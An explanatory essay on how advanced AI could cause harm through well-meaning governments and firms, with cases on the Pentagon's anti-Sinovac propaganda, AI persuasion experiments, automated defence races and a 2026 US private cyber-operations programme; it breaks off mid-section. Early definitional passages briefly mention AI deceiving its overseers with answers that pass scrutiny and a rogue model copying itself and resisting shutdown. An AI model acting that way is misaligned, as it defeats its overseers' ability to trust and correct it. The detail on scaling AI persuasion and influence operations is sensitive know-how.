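# How advanced AI could cause harm through well-meaning states and firms

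## Harm without a villain or a malfunction

Most writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deals with people who use an AI system for a bad purpose, such as a gang breaking into a hospital's computers, or with systems that do something neither their developer nor their user wanted. A smaller body of work examines cases in which a government tries to protect its citizens, or a company tries to serve its customers and shareholders, and the AI does roughly what they ask, yet people are seriously harmed. The idea is older than AI. Economists have long studied factories that pollute a river without any ill will toward the towns downstream, and scholars of international relations have written extensively about states that slide into war while each believes it is defending itself.

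Three conditions pick out the cases that belong here:

1. The actor, a state or a firm, sincerely aims at the welfare of the people it exists to serve (its constituents) and does not seek harm to anyone else as an end in itself.
2. The AI does roughly what the actor intends.
3. Serious harm follows anyway, either for outsiders, meaning people who feel the effects of the decision without being constituents, or for everyone.

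From here on, "well-meaning" describes an actor that meets the first condition. This rules out a general who uses AI surveillance to stage a coup for his own benefit. The second condition rules out a rogue model that copies itself to outside servers and resists shutdown. It also rules out simple product defects, such as a medical chatbot that hurts people by getting a dose wrong. The word "roughly" is there because no real system does exactly what its owner wants. A fair check is to imagine the software without its faults. If the harm disappears, the case does not meet the condition. The third condition sets a minimum level of harm. It excludes a bakery's loss of trade to a rival with better AI forecasts, because ordinary competition produces such losses every day.

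Leaving out villains and malfunctions rules out many of the AI harms usually listed. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could lead to very bad outcomes, includes headings for catastrophic misuse, loss of control over misaligned AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

Misuse is harm that people cause by directing AI to bad ends. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, defines both terms more narrowly. It counts harm as misuse only if a user intentionally instructs the system to cause it against the developer's wishes, and as misalignment only if the system *knowingly* causes harm the developer did not want, for instance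 by giving its overseers answers that it knows are false but that pass their scrutiny. The paper treats mistakes as a separate category, such as when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Older writing tends to group misalignment and mistakes together as "accidents".

Authors also disagree about whether misuse requires malice. In the DeepMind scheme, the user is an adversary. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* also counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards, so a well-meaning ministry that rushed a system into service would be a misuser under its definition but not under DeepMind's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks" from widespread deployment, and warns that a risk can fall into several categories. Authors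 dispute how well any of these schemes covers well-meaning actors.

### The structural perspective

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the best-known argument that misuse and accident are too few categories. They objected that people who use these categories consider only the last step in the chain of causes, which is either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culpable. Often the chain is much longer, and the harm could have been prevented at an earlier step.

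One historical example is the railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War's origins, the interlocking schedules of European railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis full of defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. The trains ran as planned, and nobody misused them. Each German army corps needed 280 trains, according to HistoryNet, which makes the rigidity of the schedules believable. Germany's war plan also depended on mobilising faster than Russia and beating France before turning east, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less workable.

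Historians have argued for a century over how far railways caused the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Derrick's talk for the British National Archives, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, contrasts this with the view that the alliances caused the war and the railways were a catalyst. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg considers the claim that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process that would normally have ended in a settlement. He calls it "largely correct" but qualifies that judgement, because only the military measures, and the danger they created, had made anyone negotiate seriously. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a merely local punishment of Serbia. If Copeland is right, 1914 is a poor example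 of a war among well-meaning states, but it can still support Zwetsloot and Dafoe's narrower point that a technology can work as designed and still make a bad outcome more likely.

One of the two questions Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked about AI is how it changes the situation in which people decide. Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and better data processing might let one state track missiles and submarines that were previously safe. Even a state with purely defensive motives could then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have raised the odds of fighting, even if the fighting itself involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

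The other question is how existing incentives shape the way people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated it with a crash in March 2018, when a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Early commentators blamed the software's vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected her early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They wrote that the engineers feared jerky braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was thinking of cutting the unit. Employees had given Business Insider a similar account, in which a planned demonstration ride for the chief executive was part of the motive.

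Nine months after their article, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which complicated the story. The car had two braking systems. Volvo's factory-fitted one shut off whenever Uber's software drove, and both companies gave engineering reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's own software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other",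 discarded her tracking history at each switch, and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

So early commentators had a point about the software, and the Uber crash falls outside the subject under the second condition above, because the car did not do what Uber wanted. The crash is also an awkward fit for the structural argument. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. But the board also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported that the NTSB's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the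 last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", which is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about last steps.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking whether a risk would fall much if one agent were more careful or better motivated. Misuse and accident risks would, because stopping the malicious user or giving the engineer more patience reduces the danger. A structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which actors decide, so changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. The Tempe crash alone is an accident by this test, because one attentive operator would probably have been enough to prevent it. But replacing one operator, or even one firm, would do much less to lower the rate of such crashes across an industry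 where every firm feels pressure to show progress.

### Externalities and the security dilemma

Two older concepts explain how well-meaning actors can cause harm when they work within a bad structure. The first is the externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide on the action, such as factory pollution that affects people downstream. Well-meaning actors are, if anything, especially prone to externalities. A board that is scrupulous about its duty to shareholders, or a minister devoted to the voters, has no built-in reason to count losses among people they do not answer to. Courts and regulators can force them to take those losses into account within a country, but, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out, no overarching authority can do so between countries.

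The security dilemma is the form this problem takes between states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Bars on the windows protect a householder without threatening the neighbours, but states have few measures like that. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. When Ramsay MacDonald explained British naval policy to the Japanese between the wars, he said that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis accepted that but thought it irrelevant, because the problem lay in the policy's consequences.

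Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 in which officials reasoned their way into the dilemma. They were considering a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would still be spent. The officials therefore favoured building, without mentioning the option in which neither side built.

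### Two states that automate their defences

The same reasoning carries over to AI. Suppose two states, A and B, each face the risk of a sudden missile or cyber attack from the other. At present an officer has to approve every response. Each government could instead install an automated defence that detects an attack and answers it within seconds, and each asks only what would keep its own citizens safest. Take the present level of safety as 0 and use these invented figures:

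- Having the faster defence while the rival still waits for an officer is worth 4, because the rival is less likely to try anything.
- Having the slower defence costs 6.
- The system itself costs 1.
- If both states automate, the speed advantages cancel, but a false alarm on one side can now set off the other side's system before anyone can intervene. That risk costs each of them 2.

In each cell of the table the first number is the result for A's citizens and the second the result for B's.

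| | B keeps its officers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its officers** | 0, 0 | −6, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, −6 | −3, −3 |

Automating is better for A's citizens whatever B does. They get 3 instead of 0 if B keeps its officers, and −3 instead of −6 if B automates. B's government reasons the same way, so both countries end up at −3 when they could have stayed at 0. Neither can improve its result alone, since going back to officers would drop it to −6. Both systems work as specified. Game theorists call this pattern a Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of such scenarios for testing AI models, has a similar one about a defence minister who must choose between limiting and accelerating autonomous weapons.

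The table gives each state a gain of 3 from being ahead, but a truly peaceable government might reasonably see no value in that. Suppose we set the value of being faster to 0 and change nothing else. A state that automates alone now gets −1, and the best outcome for both states is that neither automates. Jervis calls this pattern a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all hold their posts but may each chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will. Cooperation is much easier in this game, but it can still fail. If *p* is the chance A assigns to B automating, A expects −6*p* from keeping its officers and −1 − 2*p* from automating. On these numbers, even a government with no ambition at all should automate once *p* exceeds one quarter.

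Jervis thought that fear of being exploited, here the −6, drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could absorb a first blow would have time to wait and see. In the example, if the loss from being slower fell below 3, a state would no longer gain by matching a rival's automation. The dilemma also weakens when defence is easier than attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says it is unsettled which of the two AI favours, and points to Ukraine, where cheap drones and constant surveillance have helped defenders by making massed armoured assaults ruinously expensive.

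*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the externality into a formula. State *i*'s security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by a rivalry coefficient ψ (psi):

*Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ*

Each unit of capability a state adds raises its own security by one unit and lowers the other state's by ψ units. If both add one unit, each state's security changes by 1 − ψ, so both become less secure if ψ is greater than 1. This calculation leaves out safety work. If such work slows capability down, a state that pauses alone to do it falls behind, and the paper concludes that competing states push safety toward the lowest level they can get away with.

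### How to tell whether an actor means well

The example assumes good intentions, but in real cases they are the hardest of the three conditions to establish, because sincere and insincere governments say much the same things. Trachtenberg describes leaders on both sides in July 1914 who took care to make the opponent look like the aggressor, partly to keep the support of their own publics. Good intentions can also fail to last because, as Jervis noted, decision makers cannot bind their successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state building powerful AI might convince others that its intent is benign. Much of it concerns costly signals, which are steps that would require too great a sacrifice from a state with worse intentions for it to fake them.

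Sincerity also comes in degrees. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the idea that giving up AI regulation makes a country safer, finds both companies that profit from light rules and policymakers who "genuinely seek security" behind the same policy. A firm may be devoted to its shareholders and careless of its customers, although both are its constituents. An official may believe in the mission and also want the promotion. The first condition is still useful, but a given actor will often meet it only mostly, or only toward some constituents.

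The next six cases range from documented events to hypothetical scenarios. The US military did spread covert messages about Chinese vaccines, while an economy of loyal AI systems that gradually stops serving people is so far a thought experiment. Each case has to meet the three conditions separately, and it may fully meet two but only half meet the third. In documented cases, evidence has to establish the motives. In a hypothetical scenario, the author stipulates good intentions, so the doubt is instead about whether each step in the threat model (the account of how the harm comes about, who acts and why) would follow from the one before.

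## Influence campaigns: the US military's covert messages about Chinese vaccines and what followed

In the spring of 2020 the US military began a covert social media campaign against Chinese medical aid, and soon against Chinese vaccines, in the Philippines and other developing countries. The public learned the full story in June 2024 from the Reuters investigation *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, which drew on interviews with more than two dozen officials, contractors, analysts and researchers. The campaign used hardly any AI, but it is a useful first case because its motives are unusually well documented and because US special operations forces, who ran part of it, have since sought AI that could do such work on a much larger scale.

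### The campaign against Sinovac

In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. Chinese intelligence operatives used fake accounts to spread a similar story about a US Army laboratory. China was also sending masks and ventilators abroad and promising vaccines, while the US vaccine programme put Americans first. US commanders feared that the Philippines and its neighbours would move closer to China. They had more reason to worry that July, when the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, asked Xi Jinping for early access to a Chinese vaccine and vowed in the same speech to stop challenging China's expansion in the South China Sea.

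General Jonathan Braga, who commanded special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed Washington to fight back online. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. "We're stooping lower than the Chinese and we should not be doing that," one of them told Reuters. A few years earlier their opposition might have stopped the campaign, because the Pentagon needed embassy officials' approval for psychological operations in peacetime. But in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders act without the diplomats' approval.

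Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, then posted under the names of invented Filipinos. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X, almost all created in the summer of 2020 and centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". One post suggested that the Chinese vaccine might be rat poison. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslim audiences and played up a rumour that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, the maker of the main Chinese vaccine used in the Philippines, said its product contained nothing from pigs. Many religious authorities held that Muslims could take a life-saving vaccine even if it contained pork gelatin.

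Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that Facebook staff had easily spotted the accounts. The military promised to stop spreading COVID propaganda but did not. Facebook then took the matter to the new Biden administration, and by spring 2021 the National Security Council had ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages, although Reuters found some that ran through April.

The Pentagon later conceded much of this in a document it sent to the Philippine government. *US admits to spreading anti-Sinovac propaganda in Philippines during Covid-19* (2024), a Reuters follow-up carried by The Express Tribune, reports that the department acknowledged in the document that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy and had made "some missteps", and said the vaccine messages ended in August 2021. A Pentagon spokesman still denied that the US military was responsible for the particular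 posts Reuters had printed, but would not say whether contractors were.

### How much harm it did

Sinovac's vaccine reached the Philippines in March 2021 and was the main one available there for about a year. By June, when Duterte threatened to jail people who refused vaccination, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines* (Amit, Pepito and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share fully vaccinated had risen to 30% by 16 September. Almost 24,000 Filipinos had died of COVID when Duterte made his threat. Three years later, The Diplomat (2024) gave a confirmed total of 66,864, the third-highest toll per head in the region, but Reuters called the country's death rate the region's worst.

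How much of this the campaign caused is unknown. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died as a result. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, nevertheless wrote that the campaign "will have cost lives", and the Singapore commentary site Fulcrum judged that it "likely exacerbated" the country's difficulties. Neither measured the campaign's effect, and no later study seems to have done so. There is also little general research on the question. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, includes a Philippine survey of 157 people but notes that all of them had been vaccinated, so the survey cannot show how misinformation affected the wider community.

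There are good reasons to doubt that the effect was large. Filipinos had already been through a vaccine scare. In 2016 the government began giving schoolchildren a new dengue vaccine, and more than 800,000 had received it before reports emerged that it could make the disease worse in children who had never had dengue. Trust in vaccines collapsed, and measles and polio returned. In *Interrogating COVID-19 vaccine intent in the Philippines*, Caple, Dimaano and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,193 people online in January 2021, before any COVID vaccine had arrived, and about 85% lacked confidence in a Chinese one. When Amit and colleagues interviewed 35 Filipinos that summer, several wanted any brand but Sinovac, and one pointed out that the company had not at first published its trial results. Vaccines were also scarce worldwide, so hesitancy explains only part of the low figure for June.

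None of this evidence shows that the campaign was harmless. By January 2021 the fake accounts had been running for about half a year, so Caple's survey does not show what Filipinos thought beforehand. Its respondents were also volunteers, and 84% of them had a university education. Interviews would not reveal the Pentagon's role either, because people seldom know who started a rumour they have picked up.

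The posts could have done serious harm even if they influenced very few people. Suppose they kept one in a thousand of the 70 million people in the target group, or 70,000 people, from being vaccinated. If each had the average Filipino's risk of dying of COVID over the whole pandemic, and the vaccine would have removed that risk, the campaign caused about 40 deaths. The assumptions are crude, and an effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics.

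### Whether the officers meant well

Of the three conditions set out earlier, good intentions are the most disputed here. A Pentagon spokeswoman told Reuters that the military uses social media to counter "malign influence attacks" on the United States and its allies, and China had started the exchange of false stories about the virus. A senior officer involved in the campaign said America had done a poor job of sharing vaccines with its partners, "So what was left to us was to throw shade on China's." Think Global Health similarly concluded that a government unable and unwilling to compete with China's aid had left itself few other options. On this reading, the officers were trying to preserve an alliance but used the wrong means.

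Another senior officer's account is harder to defend. He told Reuters that "we weren't looking at this from a public health perspective" and that the aim was to "drag China through the mud". In that account, the harm to Filipinos was a textbook externality, because nobody wanted them to die but their health did not enter into the decision. But the wish to humiliate a rival is closer to revenge than to protecting Americans, and an internal review found other messages that a senior defence official described as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The broken promise to Facebook does not suggest good faith either.

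The campaign may also have failed Americans, even judged by its own aims. The diplomats expected it to damage an alliance that was already in trouble. Greg Treverton, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, said it should have been in America's interest to vaccinate as many people as possible, and the Center for Global Development made a similar point about infectious disease as a threat to US security. The Pentagon stood by the programme when the story broke, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, but within two weeks it told Manila that the campaign had been "misaligned with our priorities". The officers could have been sincere and still mistaken about the national interest, so this evidence counts more against their judgement than their motives. The campaign meets the first condition about halfway.

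The second condition, that the AI does roughly what the actor intends, hardly applies because people ran the accounts. The campaign probably caused serious harm, but no one has measured it.

### From fake personas to paid advertising

In the summer of 2022 Twitter and Meta removed a large set of accounts that promoted pro-Western messages in Central Asia and the Middle East, and gave the data to outside researchers. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) analysed the material, which included 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts. Some of the accounts belonged to an acknowledged US government programme. The rest were covert, and the report did not determine their origin, but Reuters later wrote that the Pentagon's own review had examined some of them.

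The operators posed as independent news outlets and as invented people, whose faces they made with a generative adversarial network, an early kind of image-making AI. These faces are the clearest use of AI at this stage. The propaganda attracted little attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a link to the US military.

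The Pentagon ordered a review of its online operations a month after the report. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026), one of the report's co-authors, describes what looks like the next stage. She started from two Pentagon-linked news sites that The Intercept had found in April 2026 and traced a network of seven, in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Spanish and Tagalog. The sites share a codebase, and four of them share a tracking tag with an older site that named Central Command as its sponsor. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that handled the anti-vaccine campaign, was running Google advertisements for all seven. DiResta cautions that this does not prove who commissions or edits the articles.

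Fake personas no longer promoted the sites. The sites' main X accounts drew more than 67 million views, and the Spanish-language account of Entorno Diario, a Latin American site, got over 56 million of those from 227 tweets. Its English-language account posted similar material and got 2,426 views from 135 tweets. X has no full public archive of advertisements, so DiResta had to infer that somebody had paid for the Spanish account's audience, but it is hard to think of another explanation for so large a gap. Views are a weak measure of influence because they only count how often a post appeared on a screen, and nobody has shown that these posts changed anyone's mind.

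The content had also become much more accurate. DiResta recovered 553 Entorno Diario articles. About 70% mentioned China, and none appeared to portray Chinese involvement in Latin America favourably. She then checked 42 articles that the site had promoted on X, with help from two large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The events they described had nearly always happened, and the quotations were usually genuine. She found one major factual error, in an article that confused a Colombian criminal group with a Mexican one.

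### Why checking claims one at a time misses the slant

One Entorno Diario article connected the murder of a woman in Bogotá with a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital. The murder happened, the hospital was more than two years late, and an ambulance had taken the victim to a hospital farther away. A fact-checker would pass each of these statements, but together they suggest that the Chinese company was partly to blame for her death.

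The choice of stories misleads in a different way. Suppose a reader thinks the failure rate of Chinese building projects is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. She then reads three accurate articles, each about a failed project. If she treats them as a fair sample, each failure is five times as likely under the higher rate, so three are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as likely, and she becomes more than 99% sure that half of all projects fail. But suppose the editor prints only failures. There are enough failed projects to fill the site at either rate, so she would have read the same sort of articles in both cases. The articles are therefore no evidence about the rate, and she should still think 10% and 50% equally likely.

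Checking the three articles would not have helped her, because all three are true. She needed to know how the editor chose them, or at least who was paying. Readers of the real sites had the same problem. DiResta counted about 31 replies in which Grok, the AI assistant built into X, fact-checked Entorno Diario's posts for 24 users. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed the individual claims but never identified any of the sites as funded by the US government. One user asked who was paying to advertise a tweet, and another suspected that an Arabic site was Israeli propaganda, but DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the sponsor.

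The Pentagon's shift from false claims to selective stories is an improvement. Newspapers and lobby groups select stories too, and a slanted article about mining does far less damage than a lie about a vaccine. But a rule against false statements, which would have prohibited the rat-poison post, would hardly restrict the newer method.

### The request for AI agents

The fake personas and advertisements could not hold conversations with millions of people, because that would have taken too many staff. In August 2025 The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* described a list of technologies that US Special Operations Command hoped to acquire within five to seven years. The list included software that would use several LLM agents, each with its own role, to "increase the scale of influence operations". LLM agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. The stated reason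 for wanting the software was that online discussion moves too fast for military staff to keep up.

The command wanted a system that would read what people were posting, assess the situation and reply in line with the military's objectives. The system was to "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material to cite in friendly arguments. It was also to gain access to the profiles, networks and systems of people who tried to discredit the military's messages, and use what it found to write messages aimed at them. Planners would first test campaigns on simulated audiences, up to "comprehensive models of entire societies".

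This wish list does not show that any such system exists. A spokesman for the command said that the department's rules require human oversight of AI and that these operations do not target the American public. The second assurance offers no protection to people in other countries, such as Filipinos or Peruvians.

### How persuasive AI has become

The best evidence on whether such a system could work comes from experiments on political opinion in Britain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in the journal Science, reports the largest set. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them of a set position. The persuasive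 effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

A conversation with an AI model moved people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a percentage point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, but the training a model received after its initial training could matter more than its size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

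The team also built a cheap method of its own. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to work best. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

Of eight strategies, telling the model to supply evidence worked best. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, and did better than storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. But it also made the model's claims less accurate. Across the experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the evidence instruction and 78% under the others. The team estimated that an AI set up for maximum persuasion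 would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of pushing a model to produce as many claims as it can. A well-meaning ministry could therefore ask a model to persuade people about a vaccine, without telling it to lie, and still get a system that makes more false claims than an ordinary chatbot, including some about the vaccine's safety.

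A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

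| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied its replies improved slightly, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

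Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about equally, and listeners' sense that their partner had lied was nearly unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, though, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. In the comparison with canvassers, AI raised donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

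The participants in both sets of experiments were paid volunteers, and the typical conversation in the first comparison with human persuaders lasted 14 minutes. Few people will spend that long discussing Chinese mining with a stranger. Getting people's attention is therefore still the bottleneck, and the 67 million views in DiResta's network do not solve it, because getting someone to glance at a message is much easier than holding their attention for a quarter of an hour.

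AI mainly reduces the cost of talking to the people who do engage, because labour no longer limits the number of conversations. A million 14-minute conversations would take human staff about 233,000 hours. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers earned, wages would come to roughly £33 million, and the campaign would also have to find enough fluent speakers of Tagalog or Uzbek.

### Should democracies use these tools?

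In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Yayboke argues that the United States faces growing AI-powered attacks and makes too little use of AI to go on the offensive. He says AI agents could map a closed information environment such as China's, work out whom to address and when, and help write the content. He would keep these tools away from domestic audiences and have humans check the work at several points, and he says that AI-made content "should never encourage, condone, or otherwise excuse civilian harm". He is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a company in the field, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often advises the US military, similarly told The Intercept that China and Russia already run large AI-enabled campaigns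 and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses".

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin". The anti-Sinovac campaign is an example. Chinese officials spread a false story about the US Army, American officers answered with false stories about Chinese vaccines, and China's foreign ministry could then say with some justification that Washington manipulates social media. A planner in Beijing who read the Special Operations Command's list would see in it the same argument for more AI propaganda that Marcellino sees in China's programmes. This is another case of the security dilemma, with the two sides competing over opinion in third countries. Kate Starbird, who studies online misinformation, also objected in Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda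 Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* that democracies that run such operations undermine the trust they depend on.

The argument from necessity is weaker for influence campaigns than for missiles, because it is not clear that a state loses much by declining to match its rival. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that Russia's AI propaganda programme is "not very good" and that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". The experiments of 2026 cast doubt on the second judgement for one-to-one conversation, at least where people are willing to talk. But even a government that takes the threat seriously can respond without copying its rival, by exposing the rival's network or, in a case like the Philippines, by sending vaccines sooner.

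Yayboke's rule about civilian harm would have forbidden the anti-vaccine posts, but it would probably have failed in practice because it relied on officers to notice the danger, and they were not looking at public health. Diplomats did object, but the 2019 order had taken away their power to stop the operation. The Pentagon has since rescinded parts of that order, and commanders must again work closely with US diplomats in the country concerned. This is probably the most useful reform from the affair, but it fits poorly with the AI system that Special Operations Command wants to buy. Embassy staff can read a campaign plan and object to it, but they cannot review replies that an AI system sends to thousands of people within seconds. They would have to object before launch, when nobody yet knows what the system will write.

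## Defensive cyber operations: the 2026 US programme for private companies

A new US programme enlists private companies to break into the computers of foreign criminals, with written human approval as the main safeguard. The programme is based on a presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). Its stated aim is to protect American citizens and businesses from fraud and other online crime by foreign gangs. The memorandum does not mention AI, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that it does not bar AI agents from the programme.

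According to a White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), American consumers reported more than $20.8 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and one in seven young people who suffered sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) as minors reported harming themselves in response. Ordinary policing often cannot reach the culprits. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that Russian intelligence services have long tolerated or protected criminal hackers and have sometimes recruited them.

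The programme therefore meets the condition of good intentions more easily than the Pentagon's campaign in the Philippines did. It also involves other motives, because the companies may sign commercial agreements with the businesses whose information they use to propose operations, and some large victims want to hit back.

### What the memorandum allows

The White House memorandum defines two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company enters a computer system without the owner's permission and tries to collect information undetected. In an effects operation, a company manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems, data or the physical equipment that computers control.

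Companies must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. Each department appoints one of the programme's two directors, who must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation with "critical outcomes", meaning one likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, follow procedures for minimising the intrusion, and notify the government at once. The departments may demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

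These restrictions matter, but they protect Americans better than they protect other people. The duty to stop covers any activity outside the approved limits, but all three examples in the text concern American people or systems, so a clinic in Brazil would have to rely on the general wording. The bar on critical outcomes applies to harm that is "likely", which on an ordinary reading does not rule out an operation with a one in five chance of killing somebody. A company that comes to believe an approved operation *may* have such an outcome must report this immediately, but that clause does not itself order the company to stop. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to sue under it. Defense One found that the public text does not explain who would be responsible if a contractor followed an approved plan based on wrong intelligence.

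Detailed operating procedures were due within 60 days, by 11 October, and the directors cannot approve any operation that does not comply with them. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still moving to appoint leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. News coverage into November mentioned no finished procedures. Officials may have issued them quietly, since a classified annex governs much of the process.

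The programme may also stay small. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives of companies able to act at scale will accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks.

### The presumption about foreign governments

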